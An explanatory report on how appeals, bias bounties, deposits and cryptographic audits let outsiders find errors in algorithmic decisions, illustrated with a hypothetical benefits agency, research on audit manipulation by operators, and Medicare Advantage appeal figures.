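# Challenge and bounty schemes for finding errors in automated decisions

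## What a challenge scheme is and why outsiders are used

A challenge scheme lets people outside an organisation dispute decisions the organisation makes by algorithm, and requires someone to rule on each dispute. Some schemes also pay people who prove an error. Challenge schemes matter most where a mistake would seriously harm the person the decision is about. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) gives examples from government: child services workers use predictive models to help choose which families to investigate, and welfare agencies use algorithms to determine who is eligible for benefits.

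The *operator* is the organisation that runs the automated system and is responsible for its decisions. A *challenger* is anyone outside the operator who claims that a decision, or a pattern of decisions, is wrong. The *judge* is the person, panel or fixed procedure that rules on that claim. An *appeal* is a challenge to a decision by the person it affects.

A *bounty* is a payment to a challenger for a confirmed error. A *deposit* is money that an operator or a challenger puts up in advance and forfeits if the judge rules against them. The *challenge window* is the period in which outsiders can dispute an output before it becomes final.

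### One challenge, from decision to correction

A hypothetical benefits agency decides 100,000 applications a year by algorithm and refuses 20,000. Of those refusals, 2,000 are wrong, and each wrong refusal costs the applicant $3,000, for a total of $6 million a year. If every grant is correct, the agency can truthfully report that 98% of its decisions are right, even though one in ten refusals is wrong.

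Suppose one of the 2,000 is a part-time cleaner whose employer paid her several months of back wages in March. The system treats the March figure as her normal monthly pay, which puts her above the income limit, and the agency refuses her. Its letter gives the reason and allows her 30 days to object, a period called the challenge window. If she doesn't object in that time, the refusal becomes final even though it is wrong.

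She appeals in the second week and encloses her payslips for February and April. The judge, here a reviewer who can overturn the decision, compares the payslips with the income figure in the file and rules that the refusal was an error. The agency then pays her the $3,000. This settles her case but doesn't correct the fault that caused the error. The same treatment of back pay has probably produced other refusals, and somebody has to look for them.

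### What outsiders know, and what checking costs

The cleaner won because she knew something the agency did not. Nothing in its data marked the March payment as unusual, so a second official with the same data would probably have refused her again. The simplest reason to use outsiders is that the person affected often has the missing fact and a financial motive to provide it, in this case $3,000.

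Some errors cannot be seen in any single file, so finding them takes outsiders who can compare many files. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) cites the work of Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, who uncovered racial bias in an algorithm that affected millions of patients, as an example of a bias that takes significant analysis and resources to find. No patient could have seen it in her own treatment. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021) credits academics and investigative reporters with much of what is known about the harm AI systems do, although they can see only part of the systems they study and developers often treat them as opponents. Outsiders therefore already find errors without a scheme, but a scheme can give them better access and a reason to report their findings to the operator.

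An operator might prefer to have its own staff check the algorithm's output for mistakes. Green compared 41 policy documents that prescribe or recommend such oversight in government with the research on how people work with algorithms. The great majority of that research suggests that people cannot reliably do what the policies expect. This weakens the case for relying on inside reviewers, but it is not evidence that challenge schemes work. Green instead proposes that an agency be required to justify an algorithm in writing and win public approval before using it. The finding should also concern anyone who has to appoint a judge, because a reviewer who hears an appeal with the algorithm's answer on the screen may defer to it just as the first official did. The appeal does, however, give the reviewer new evidence, such as the payslips, and an argument for a different answer.

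Outsiders are also used because they save time and effort. In *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, Lupia and McCubbins (1994) identified three ways a legislature can find out what its officials are doing: it can monitor them directly, rely on what they report, or listen to a knowledgeable third party. Direct monitoring takes time and effort, which cancels much of the benefit of delegating the work. Officials have the information but may be reluctant to share it. A third party saves the legislature the work of monitoring but may have its own reasons to mislead.

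The benefits agency has all three problems too. It automated its decisions to save staff time, and rechecking all 20,000 refusals by hand would use up the time it saved. With appeals, it reviews a refusal only when someone objects.

A challenge scheme moves part of the work of checking a decision to the applicant, who has to find the payslips, write the letter and wait, just after losing money she was entitled to. A researcher with no claim of her own has no reason to do this work unless somebody pays her, which is the basic argument for rewards.

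### Police patrols and fire alarms

The usual names for the two ways of supervising come from *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984), which is about how the United States Congress oversees federal agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress routinely inspects agencies by reading documents, commissioning studies, observing in the field and holding hearings (Magazinnik, *Introduction to the American Political Process*, MIT lecture slides). In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress waits for complaints from citizens and interest groups and acts on those. It gives these groups and citizens access to information and standing to challenge decisions in court, and makes it easier for them to act together.

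McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators prefer fire alarms. As Magazinnik summarises the reasoning, members of Congress want to be re-elected, so they gain most by attending to their constituents' complaints, and interest groups pay for the monitoring. This explains why alarms suit legislators, but it doesn't show whether alarms catch most of the errors. The benefits agency can be used to test that.

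Suppose the agency has enough staff to review 1,000 refusals a year, 10% of refusals are wrong, and correcting each error restores $3,000 to the applicant. If the agency draws 1,000 files at random, it should find about 100 errors and restore $300,000. If it reviews challenges instead, the result depends on the *confirmation rate*, the share of submitted challenges that the judge finds to be right. If 1,000 applicants appeal and the judge confirms 400 of the appeals, the same amount of reviewing restores $1.2 million. On average, reviewing a random file restores $300, while reviewing a challenge restores $3,000 times the confirmation rate. Reviewing challenges therefore restores more money than reviewing random files as long as the confirmation rate is above 10%.

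A patrol, unlike an alarm, lets the agency estimate its overall error rate. If a random sample of 1,000 files contains 100 errors, the agency can estimate that about 10% of all its refusals are wrong, give or take two percentage points. From 400 successful appeals it can infer only that at least 400 refusals were wrong, because appeals don't count the other 1,600 people wrongly refused, who may not have understood the letter or had time to answer it. But a patrol doesn't help most of the people wrongly refused (1,900 of the 2,000 in this case), and the inspector sees only what is in the file, so an error like the cleaner's can pass inspection.

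Fire alarms also miss almost all errors in the client's favour. Cameron and Gordon (2021), in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, draw on a model by the economist Canice Prendergast in which a bureaucrat's client complains about a benefit denied but keeps quiet about a benefit granted, whether or not the grant was justified. Students do the same with low and high marks. An agency will therefore never learn of a wrong grant from appeals. If it judged its system by appeals alone, it might also loosen its criteria to avoid the trouble that refusals cause, rather than because the criteria were wrong. Routine inspection of grants can correct for this, and a challenge scheme is no substitute for it.

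Alarms can also ring too often. Cameron and Gordon describe work by Beim, Hirsch and Kastellec on American appeals courts, where a judge who dissents from her colleagues alerts the Supreme Court to a possible departure from its doctrine. If her views are too extreme, she dissents over minor matters, and the higher court may stop paying attention. Lupia and McCubbins argue that anyone who reports to a less informed party has the opportunity to lie, so the designer has to reduce the motive to lie. One method in their model is to penalize the sender of a false report. A challenge scheme can do this by requiring a deposit that the challenger loses if the report is false.

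The comparison with Congress makes challenge schemes look better than they are in one respect. In the 1984 account, complaints go to Congress, which has authority over the agency and can punish it. In many schemes for automated decisions, they go to the operator, which made the error, may have to pay for it, and often wrote the rules for complaining. This conflict of interest causes many of the schemes' problems.

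### Where the idea came from

Appeals against official decisions are far older than computers. Bounties for errors come from software security, where companies pay outsiders who report a flaw privately instead of exploiting or selling it. Netscape opened such a "bug bounty" in 1995 for a test version of its Navigator browser, and by 2016 Google was paying $3 million a year in bounties, according to Rubinovitz in *Bias Bounty Programs as a Method of Combatting Bias in AI*.

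In 2018 the bounty idea spread from software flaws to unfair automated decisions. That May, *A Call For Algorithm Bounty Hunters* (Today's General Counsel, 2018) summarised an article by the legal scholar Amit Elazari Bar On, who wanted a market for "algorithmic auditors" and warned that researchers who take decision systems apart risk legal liability. In *We Need Bug Bounties for Bad Algorithms*, Elazari Bar On advised companies to start cautiously, with unpaid reporting or a few invited researchers.

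A few months later, Rubinovitz proposed that large companies which already ran bug bounties should pay for reports of bias too. People who suffered from a biased system could at best hope for press coverage, an apology and perhaps a fix. The proposal let each company define bias according to its own values. This is a serious weakness, since a company can then reject an awkward finding by defining bias to exclude it. The benefits agency has less room to do this, because the law sets out who is entitled to the money.

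In 2020, Brundage and colleagues, 59 authors from AI companies, universities and research institutes, recommended that AI developers pilot bounties for bias and safety problems. They saw too little incentive, and no formal process, for unaffiliated people to look for such problems. They left open several questions about adapting the security model, including how much to pay for problems of different severity, how to evaluate submissions, when to disclose them, and how to avoid rewarding the wrong behaviour. They also noted that a bounty might be worth paying even where no fix exists, because users benefit from knowing a system's limits.

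The Algorithmic Justice League, an organisation that campaigns against harm from AI, lists several programmes that go beyond security. They include one by Rockstar Games to find systematic errors in the software that flags cheats in its video games, and Twitter's 2021 contest to find bias in its image cropping. The League found no clear best practices among them.

Deposits and short challenge windows come instead from blockchains, which are shared ledgers that many computers keep in agreement. Having every computer repeat a long calculation would be wasteful, so protocols such as Truebit provisionally accept one party's answer and give others a limited time to dispute it, with money at stake.

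### Three channels and four ways to fail

Outsiders can bring a challenge through three main channels:

- Through an appeal, a person whom a decision affects asks the judge to overturn it.
- Through a bounty programme, anyone with the skill and the access looks for errors, usually patterns across many decisions, and the operator pays for those that the judge confirms.
- In a dispute backed by deposits, a challenger stakes money that one particular output is wrong, against money that the operator has staked on its being right.

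Appeals and bounties draw on different people. An appeal has to come from someone who was refused, such as the cleaner, which excludes a data scientist with no refusal of her own. *Everyday algorithm auditing (2021)*, a study of how ordinary users uncover harmful behaviour in algorithms, points out that bias bounties, like bug bounties, rely heavily on participants with technical expertise. The cleaner is therefore unlikely to enter one.

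Any of the three channels can fail because nobody checks. Applicants may not know that they can appeal, and researchers may find that searching for errors does not pay. This second problem, which theorists call the verifier's dilemma, gets worse as errors become rarer.

The opposite problem is too many false challenges. Rubinovitz called false reports, and the number of people needed to sort them, possibly the most cited issue with security bounties. The benefits agency refused 18,000 people correctly, and many of them will feel as wronged as the 2,000 it refused by mistake. If all 20,000 appeal, the confirmation rate drops to 10% and the agency has to read every file, the expense it set up the scheme to avoid.

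Collusion is a secret arrangement among operators, challengers or judges that defeats the scheme's purpose. An agency employee could tell a friend where an error is and share the bounty, or the agency could pay a researcher to drop a damaging claim. In either case, the scheme can look properly run from outside.

Lastly, the operator may ignore what challengers find. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties (2025)*, a survey of programmes and research, reports a critique, centred on queer users, that a company running its own bounty may have a conflict of interest and lacks incentives to use the feedback. The critique calls for community ownership of bounties and outside pressure on companies. The benefits agency could promptly pay the cleaner and everyone else who wins an appeal, yet still refuse the next applicant with back wages, because an appeal obliges it to correct the decision but not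 the system that produced it.

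## Deciding what can be challenged and giving outsiders the evidence

Someone who disputes an automated decision may be making any of four claims: that the operator did not use the system it says it uses, that the facts in one case are wrong, that the system makes more mistakes about one group than about others, or that the rule itself is unjust. Each claim needs different evidence, and a scheme that doesn't state which claims it accepts will receive all of them.

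### Four claims about one refusal

Suppose the benefits agency has announced that version 4 of its model decides every application, but the regional office that refused the cleaner still runs version 3. To prove that her refusal didn't come from the announced system, someone has to run version 4 on the data the agency held about her and get a different answer. Only the agency has both the model and the data, so she can't prove this without its help.

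Her actual complaint was about the facts, and she held the proof herself, in her payslips.

A challenger needs many files to support a claim about a group. Suppose 4,000 of the 20,000 refusals went to people with irregular pay and 800 of those were wrong, while 1,200 of the other 16,000 were wrong. One in five refusals of people with irregular pay was a mistake, compared with about one in 13 for everyone else. The agency has the files, but it doesn't know which refusals were wrong until somebody rechecks them, and it may never have recorded the trait that defines the group. The challenger usually has to combine the agency's records with a recheck of a sample and present the result in a form the judge can verify.

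A difference in refusal rates is weaker evidence than a difference in error rates, because one group may contain a larger share of people who don't qualify. Much of the research on auditing still compares how often each group receives a favourable decision (equal rates are called "demographic parity"), because an auditor can do this without knowing which decisions were correct.

The remaining claim is that the rule itself is unfair to the cleaner. If the law does count back pay as income in the month it arrives, the agency was correct to refuse her. No record can prove that the rule is unfair, because people who agree on every fact of her case can still disagree about it. A bounty pays when a judge finds that a decision departs from a standard, but she is disputing the standard. An agency that paid for arguments against its own rules would probably pay for the ones it already agreed with.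 Such complaints belong with legislatures, public consultations and, where the rule may break a higher law, the courts. A bounty can still pay for facts that bear on the argument, such as how many people the back-pay rule excludes each year.

### What each claim needs and what it costs to release

| Evidence | Claim it supports | Cost of releasing it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the decision | Wrong facts | Applicants may learn to tailor their answers; competitors may learn trade secrets |
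| The data the system used about the person | Wrong facts; wrong system | Low when it goes to that person, though a file can include data about relatives or an employer |
| Logs of the model version, time, input and output | Wrong system | Security details; storage |
| Query access, meaning the chance to submit invented cases and see the answers | Group errors | Outsiders may copy the model or learn to game it |
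| Later outcomes, such as rechecks and appeal results | Group errors | Sensitive data that can identify people even without their names |

The agency can send the cleaner her own file at little cost. But researchers looking for group errors need thousands of other people's files, which the agency can't publish. Avin and colleagues write that other industries usually solve this problem by having a third-party auditor examine the restricted data and either confirm the operator's claims or publish totals. They add that this works only if people trust the auditor and a failed audit has consequences.

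Appeal results can hide a higher error rate for one group. If people with irregular pay appeal less often than others, the agency may record fewer mistakes about them even when it makes more.

Outsiders can also gather evidence themselves. *Everyday algorithm auditing* describes five established audit designs: reading the code, surveying users, sending automated queries, creating fake accounts and hiring testers. Reading the code typically requires the operator to give auditors access to its systems. Auditors can sometimes use the other four without the operator's consent, but these suit websites better than benefits agencies, where a fake application may be a crime. For benefits agencies, surveying real applicants is the safest choice.

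A scheme should also accept evidence from people who can't do statistics. The same study describes a product team that spent months removing gender and racial bias from image-captioning software, and learned only after release that it labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches". Requiring a statistical analysis on the reporting form would probably have kept such reports out.

### Explanations that hide the real reason

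An applicant who is given a reason for her refusal can check whether it is true of her, but not whether the system used it. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares her to someone turned away from a club. A bouncer who rejects people for their skin colour will give another reason, and a single rejected guest can't prove that the bouncer is lying. This weakens any right to an explanation that entitles each person only to a single letter.

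An operator can automate false explanations of its decisions. After using a forbidden characteristic, such as age, to decide a person's case, it builds a second model that reaches the same decision for that person using only permitted information. It then presents an explanation of the second model as the explanation of its decision. Such a model is easy to find because half of all possible yes-or-no models that use only permitted information will agree with any given decision.

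To expose the lie, outsiders need to find two people who match on all the permitted information but received different answers. Le Merrer and Trédan estimated how rare such pairs are, using data on 1,000 German bank clients. They trained 30 small neural networks to predict credit risk, then took 50 clients and replaced each one's employment, sex and marital status, age and foreigner status with another client's. Replacing all of these changed the answer in 4.25% of cases, while replacing only sex and marital status changed it in 0.27%.

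If a share *p* of pairs exposes the lie, the chance that none of *n* pairs exposes it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A 99% chance of catching the operator therefore requires about 107 pairs at the higher rate and 1,704 at the lower one. Le Merrer and Trédan give 160 and 2,555 for 99% confidence, but those numbers correspond to 99.9%. Either way, the cleaner can't collect enough pairs alone. An advice charity with thousands of refusal letters might, if it could find enough clients whose circumstances match.

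### Passing the test with a different system

An operator can also show testers a different system from the one it uses on the public. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) therefore separates the question of whether the tested system is fair from the question of whether it is the system in use.

*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 Reuters report that Meta gave regulators a misleading picture in a similar way. When Japanese regulators searched Meta's public advertising library for scams, Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names they used, ran the same searches and deleted the advertisements that came up. This made the library look cleaner to the regulators, although Meta had not introduced systematic screening.

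An operator can pass an audit of group differences by falsifying very few answers. Godinot and colleagues proved that it has to change at least (*d* − *ε*) × *n*ₘᵢₙ answers, where *d* is the true gap between two groups' grant rates, *ε* is the gap the auditor will tolerate, and *n*ₘᵢₙ is the number of test cases from the smaller group.

Suppose an auditor sends the benefits agency 400 test applications, half of them with irregular pay, and tolerates a gap of five percentage points between the groups. If the true gap is 12 points, the agency can pass by changing 14 answers. If only 40 of the 400 applications have irregular pay, it only has to change three. An auditor should therefore test the groups in equal numbers, even when one is much smaller in the population.

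An operator can also answer every test honestly and replace the model afterwards. The new model has to repeat the old answers on the tested cases, in case the auditor asks again, but it can differ everywhere else. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues calculated how far the gap between groups could then move in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024). For a model flexible enough to produce any set of answers, the range is 2 minus the sum of the tested shares of the two groups. If the auditor has tested a tenth of each group, the range is 1.8 out of a possible 2, so the audit guarantees almost nothing about the new model's gap. It also follows that, for such a model, no way of choosing test cases beats a random sample with the right number from each group.

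Their experiments used three datasets and tested a tenth of each. On two of them, the most flexible models came close to the maximum range. Simple linear models left little room for manipulation on the two larger datasets. The experiments don't show that operators manipulate audits in practice, but they give the agency a good reason to use a simple model or to let auditors see inside a complex one. *Fairness Auditing* (2026) likewise concludes that an audit with a limited number of tests always leaves some room for manipulation.

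An auditor who already knows some of the right answers is harder to fool. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) studies an auditor who holds a set of cases with known answers and flags an operator whose replies disagree with too many of them. The auditor has to keep this set secret, because an operator that knows what the auditor expects can always choose replies that look both fair and honest.

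Secrecy doesn't fully solve the problem. In experiments on American employment data and photographs of celebrities, manipulation could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. When the researchers raised the number of test cases from 100 to 5,000, the gap an operator could hide without being flagged fell to zero for recognising smiles, but not in the other cases they reported. On harder tasks even an unmanipulated model makes many mistakes, so the auditor has to tolerate some disagreement, and a dishonest operator can hide manipulation within that tolerance. Benefits law settles most cases clearly, so the agency's auditor should be in a better position than someone predicting who has a job.

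### Fingerprints and tamper-evident logs

An operator can make substitution harder by committing to one model in advance with a cryptographic hash, a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Any change to the file produces a different string, and nobody has a practical way to create a second file that matches or to reconstruct the file from the string.

Before deciding any cases, the agency hashes its model, code and settings and publishes the resulting fingerprint with a date. Each refusal letter includes the fingerprint. If the cleaner claims that a different system refused her, the agency gives the model, code and settings to the judge in confidence, and the judge hashes them again. If the fingerprints differ, the agency has not handed over exactly what it first hashed. If they match, the judge can run the model on her recorded data to see whether it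 refuses her.

Publishing a model's fingerprint costs very little and keeps the model secret from the public. By itself, a fingerprint proves only that a file existed on a certain date and hasn't changed. The agency could publish the fingerprint of one model and use another, so somebody still has to compare the fingerprinted model's outputs with real decisions. Each update also needs a new fingerprint.

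The judge needs a reliable record of the cleaner's data as well. In a tamper-evident log, every entry includes the fingerprint of the entry before it, so anyone who alters an old entry has to alter all the later ones. The agency can send the latest fingerprint to an outside body each day, which makes any later rewriting detectable. It can also print the fingerprint of the cleaner's own entry on her letter, so she can show that the entry existed if it later disappears. Adding a random number to each entry stops outsiders from guessing its contents from the fingerprint.

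A log doesn't show whether the data in it were right. The cleaner's entry would prove only that the agency had recorded her March pay as her monthly wage. When Avin and colleagues wrote in 2021, standards for such records did not yet cover the range of AI applications.

### Covert test cases

A covert test case, or "canary", is a case for which the auditor already knows the live system's answer. Refused applicants can supply canaries by lending the auditor their files and refusal letters. The auditor mixes these files with the other test applications. If the test system grants a benefit that the live system refused to the same person on the same data, the agency has shown the auditor a different system from the one it uses.

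If the operator changes *m* of *n* answers and the auditor has *k* canaries, each with a probability *q* of passing for an ordinary case, the chance of catching the operator is 1 − (1 − *qm*/*n*)ᵏ. In the example with 14 changed answers out of 400 and *q* at 0.8, the auditor catches the agency 13% of the time with five canaries, 43% with 20 and 76% with 50. If the agency has to change only three answers, the auditor catches it just 26% of the time, even with 50 canaries.

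In their 2026 paper, Godinot and colleagues add a way to hide the whole test from the operator. The auditor and the operator agree on a large set of cases, and the operator commits to its answers to all of them. The auditor then retrieves a random selection through "private information retrieval", a cryptographic method that lets someone fetch records without revealing which ones. Because the operator doesn't know which cases are being tested, it can no longer correct only those. The retrieval step takes about 28 milliseconds for a 128-megabyte database.

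In one calculation, an operator tries to hide half of the racial gap in a model trained on COMPAS, an American dataset about reoffending. Using 20 canaries raised the chance of detection from 37% in an ordinary audit to 60%. For a hate-speech dataset with a small gap and a small minority group, the chance stayed below 3% even with 50 canaries.

The improvement depends on how cautious the operator is. Because the operator doesn't know which cases the auditor will draw, it has to overcorrect to be confident of passing, and in these calculations it removed the entire gap instead of half. An operator willing to accept a roughly even chance of failing could change half as many answers, and canaries would then catch it about as often as in an ordinary audit. The method also can't stop an operator from correcting its answers for the whole agreed set while treating everyone outside the set as before.

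### Proofs that keep the model secret

With a published fingerprint, the agency still has to show its model to a judge. A zero-knowledge proof removes that need: it lets one party prove that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the private data it used. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, built an auditing system on this idea, called ZkAudit. It works as follows:

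1. The operator publishes fingerprints of its training data and its finished model.
2. It publishes a proof that training on those data produced that model.
3. An outsider sends a question in the form of a program, such as one that compares the grant rates of two groups.
4. The operator runs the program on its hidden data and model. It publishes the answer with a proof that it ran the program correctly on the files it had fingerprinted.

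Anyone can check a proof in about ten milliseconds, but producing one is expensive. The cheapest audit by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tested whether a film recommendation system had ranked an item unusually low. It cost $0.42 for an answer accurate to within five percentage points and $10.59 for one accurate to within one. An audit for copyrighted material or group differences cost $108 on a set of about 1,000 flower photographs. Measuring how recommendations would change under different inputs required training the model twice and cost $8,456.

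These were small models. The method also reveals the model's architecture, and it doesn't detect deliberately corrupted training data. An operator can decline to answer a question it dislikes unless the scheme's rules require an answer.

ZkAudit shows how the benefits agency's fingerprinted model behaves, but not whether that model produced the cleaner's refusal. Showing that requires a separate proof for her decision. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) likewise distinguishes proofs about an output from proofs about training.

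Proofs of a language model's outputs are slow to produce. *zkComposer* (2026) reports that an existing system took 147.7 seconds to prove a 64-token answer (tokens are words or parts of words) on a 192-core machine that generated the answer in under a tenth of a second. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), another system took 388 seconds to prove a single run of Llama-2-7B, a fairly small language model. The paper also offers a faster method that proves only selected parts of the calculation. Anyone can verify the result in about 12 milliseconds, but the proofs are larger and disclose some of the model's internal values. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four vendors it examined offered zero-knowledge proofs of outputs, and judged such proofs far too expensive to be commercially viable for the largest models.

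An agency can wait longer for a proof than a chatbot user can. At 147.7 seconds each, proofs for all 100,000 yearly decisions would occupy one such machine for 171 days, while proofs for 1,000 appeals would take less than two days. Proofs should take much less time for a model that reads only a few numbers from an application form.

Agencies that use large language models need another approach for now. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes secure hardware for decisions on grant applications. The model runs in a protected part of the processor, and the hardware issues a signed record identifying the model. Outsiders then have to trust the hardware's manufacturer.

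### Legal protection and access for researchers

Researchers who test a system without permission take a legal risk, as Elazari Bar On warned in 2018. Automated queries and fake accounts often break a website's terms of use, and the operator may sue or close the accounts.

Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, proposed three changes to flaw reporting for general-purpose AI systems. Researchers would use standard flaw reports and follow agreed rules of conduct. Companies would run disclosure programmes that cover many kinds of flaw and protect researchers through legal safe harbours. Shared infrastructure would pass each report to everyone the flaw affects, which matters when several companies build on the same model.

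A safe harbour is an operator's promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow its rules. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues asked companies for this promise and for a second one, not to suspend researchers' accounts for good-faith testing. The legal promise is not enough on its own, because a company can also stop research by suspending an account.

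A safe harbour protects only the researchers its wording covers. The idea comes from computer security, and terms copied from there may cover only security flaws, as the United States Department of Justice's 2022 policy against prosecuting good-faith research does. A researcher who shows that the agency wrongly refuses too many people with irregular pay has not found a security flaw, so the agency's terms should name wrong decisions and group errors. Even then, the promise binds only the agency, so it doesn't protect her from prosecutors or from applicants whose data she mishandles.

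The European Union has gone further and made access a legal duty for some companies. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act applies only to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so it doesn't cover a benefits agency. Eligible researchers can obtain data that are already public on the platform. Since October 2025, researchers vetted by a national regulator have also been able to request internal data. In both cases the research has to concern "systemic risks", such as threats to fundamental rights, so Article 40 doesn't help someone contest a single decision.

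The European Commission issued its first fine under the Digital Services Act in December 2025, more than two years after the rules began to bind the largest platforms. It fined X €120 million for obstructing researchers' access to public data and for two other breaches, which concerned its paid blue checkmarks and its advertising archive. X's terms prohibited eligible researchers from collecting public data independently, for example by scraping, and its application process made access unnecessarily difficult.

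A legal right to data doesn't guarantee that the data are accurate. Godinot and colleagues cite studies in which data from TikTok's research interface did not match what users saw. Researchers who obtain records from an operator, by right or by agreement, should therefore compare a sample with what real users or applicants received.

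## Appeals by the people a decision affects

Appeals correct errors cheaply only if people who received wrong decisions appeal more often than people who received correct ones. Shavell's *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (1995) gives an economic argument for expecting this in the courts. People who lose a case often know whether the court made a mistake, and letting them choose which cases to reopen puts that knowledge to use. The higher court looks only at the cases they bring, which may cost less than making every trial more accurate.

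### A fee that separates good cases from bad ones

People who know their case is weak may still appeal if it costs them little. Shavell (1996), in *Reply to a Comment on “The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction”*, set out the condition that keeps them away. Let Rc be the average value of an appeal to someone whose decision was wrong, Rn its value to someone whose decision was right, and c the private cost of bringing it. Rc is larger than Rn because judges reverse wrong decisions more often than right ones. If c falls between the two, only people with wrong decisions appeal. If c is lower than Rn, everyone who lost appeals, but the court can add a fee f so that

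Rc > c + f > Rn

and people with weak cases stay away. If c is higher than Rc, nobody appeals, and a subsidy can bring the cost down into the same range.

Suppose an appeal to the benefits agency succeeds 70% of the time if the refusal was wrong and 10% of the time if it was right. Appealing costs the applicant $150 in time and paperwork, and a successful appeal pays $3,000. The average payment is then $2,100 for a wrongly refused applicant (Rc) and $300 for a rightly refused one (Rn). Without a fee, their average gains from appealing are $1,950 and $150, so all 20,000 refused applicants have a reason to appeal. If they all do, the judge reverses 3,200 refusals, 1,800 of them mistakenly.

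If the agency charges $200 and refunds it to anyone who wins, wrongly refused applicants lose the fee 30% of the time, which costs them $60 on average and leaves a gain of $1,890. Correctly refused applicants lose it 90% of the time, which costs them $180 on average and turns their gain into a loss of $30. Only the 2,000 wrongly refused applicants therefore appeal. The judge reads a tenth as many files, corrects the same 1,400 errors and avoids the 1,800 mistaken reversals. Like a small deposit against false reports, the refundable fee costs people with weak cases more on average, although everyone pays the same amount at the start.

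### Would the judge still read the file?

In *A Comment on “The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction”*, Schwartz (1995) objected that Shavell treated judges as automatons. If only people with good cases appeal, a judge can infer from the appeal that the decision was wrong and reverse it without reading the file. People with bad cases then have a reason to appeal too. At the benefits agency, each of them would get the $200 fee back and gain $2,850, so the fee would deter nobody. Schwartz doubted that this situation has a stable outcome.

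Shavell answered that procedural rules should make judges base their decisions on what happened at the trial and ignore the appeal itself. The teachers of civil procedure he consulted agreed that a judge who cited the appeal as a reason would be acting improperly and might have the ruling overturned. Schwartz thought this inadequate because a judge has no incentive to follow such a rule once the appeal arrives. The agency can create an incentive by requiring the reviewer to name the wrong fact in each reversal, such as the cleaner's March pay, and by checking a sample of those reasons.

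Schwartz also objected that Shavell treated appealing as a choice but took the cases that reach a trial court as given. This ignores ways of making trials more efficient and so exaggerates what appeals add. Shavell replied that even if only deserving plaintiffs sued, and always won, a trial judge could still award the wrong damages. The objection is weaker for a benefits agency, because a fee on applications would also deter people who qualify.

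### When people don't know, can't pay or have little to gain

The fee separates good cases from bad ones only if applicants know which kind they have. Suppose the refusal letter gives no reasons, and each applicant knows only that one refusal in ten is wrong. Her chance of winning is then 16%, and she gains $162 on average by appealing, even with the $200 fee. Everyone therefore appeals at that fee, and nobody appeals if the agency raises it above about $393. The agency therefore has to give reasons before it charges anyone.

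Some applicants know they are right but can't pay the fee. An average gain of $1,890 is little help to someone who has no savings and has just lost her benefit. Courts often waive fees for people on low incomes, but almost everyone who applies for an income-tested benefit would qualify for the waiver.

The effect of a fee also depends on the amount in dispute. With the $200 fee and the same chances of success, a wrongly refused applicant gains on average from appealing only if the benefit is worth more than $300, and a correctly refused applicant only if it is worth more than $3,300. The fee therefore deters valid claims for small amounts but not invalid claims for large ones. An agency that pays benefits of very different sizes would need to set the fee according to the amount in dispute, and might need to pay people to appeal over small claims. If a claim is worth $200, replacing the fee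 with a $50 subsidy gives wrongly refused applicants an average gain of $40 and correctly refused applicants an average loss of $80.

The cost of appealing also affects how carefully an operator decides. *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives* (Shavell, 2006) models an official who can predict when people will appeal. The official deviates from the correct decision only by as much as an appeal would cost, so nobody appeals. If appeals cost $150, the benefits agency could underpay each of its 80,000 successful applicants by $100 and keep $8 million a year without facing an appeal. In this model, the best policy is to subsidise the whole cost of an appeal. Officials then decide correctly to avoid appeals, so the subsidy costs nothing. This result, which seems to contradict the case for a fee, depends on officials foreseeing every appeal. When they can't, some people do appeal, and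 somebody has to pay for it. When an algorithm makes the decisions, only the people who run it can respond to the prospect of an appeal.

If instead only a tenth of the wrongly refused applicants appeal, and nobody else does, the judge receives 200 appeals and reverses 140 refusals. The agency pays $420,000 of the $6 million it owes, and 1,860 wrong refusals stand. The success rate is still 70%, the same as when all 2,000 appealed.

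### Denials of care in Medicare Advantage

American health insurance shows that real take-up of appeals can fall far below the model's. Medicare Advantage plans are privately run and provide public health cover, mainly to people over 65. They require doctors to get approval, called prior authorization, before providing some care. Some insurers use AI to review the requests, but the published figures don't separate automated decisions from human ones. The figures are therefore evidence of how people respond to denials, not of how accurate the algorithms are.

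*Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, reports that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests, or 7.7% of the total. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, up from 7.5% in 2019. Insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the appealed denials, or about 380,000. Around 3.6 million denials stood because nobody appealed them.

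Appeals succeed 80.7% of the time, so far more people would appeal if they knew their chances and could appeal easily. The amount at stake seems to explain part of the difference. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) summarises two reports by the health department's inspector general on care after a hospital stay. The last column below is the product of the two before it.

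| Type of care | Average Medicare payment per stay | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Share of all denials reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | $43,000 | 36% | 36% | 13% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | $24,000 | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Skilled nursing facility | $16,000 | 18% | 95% | 17% |

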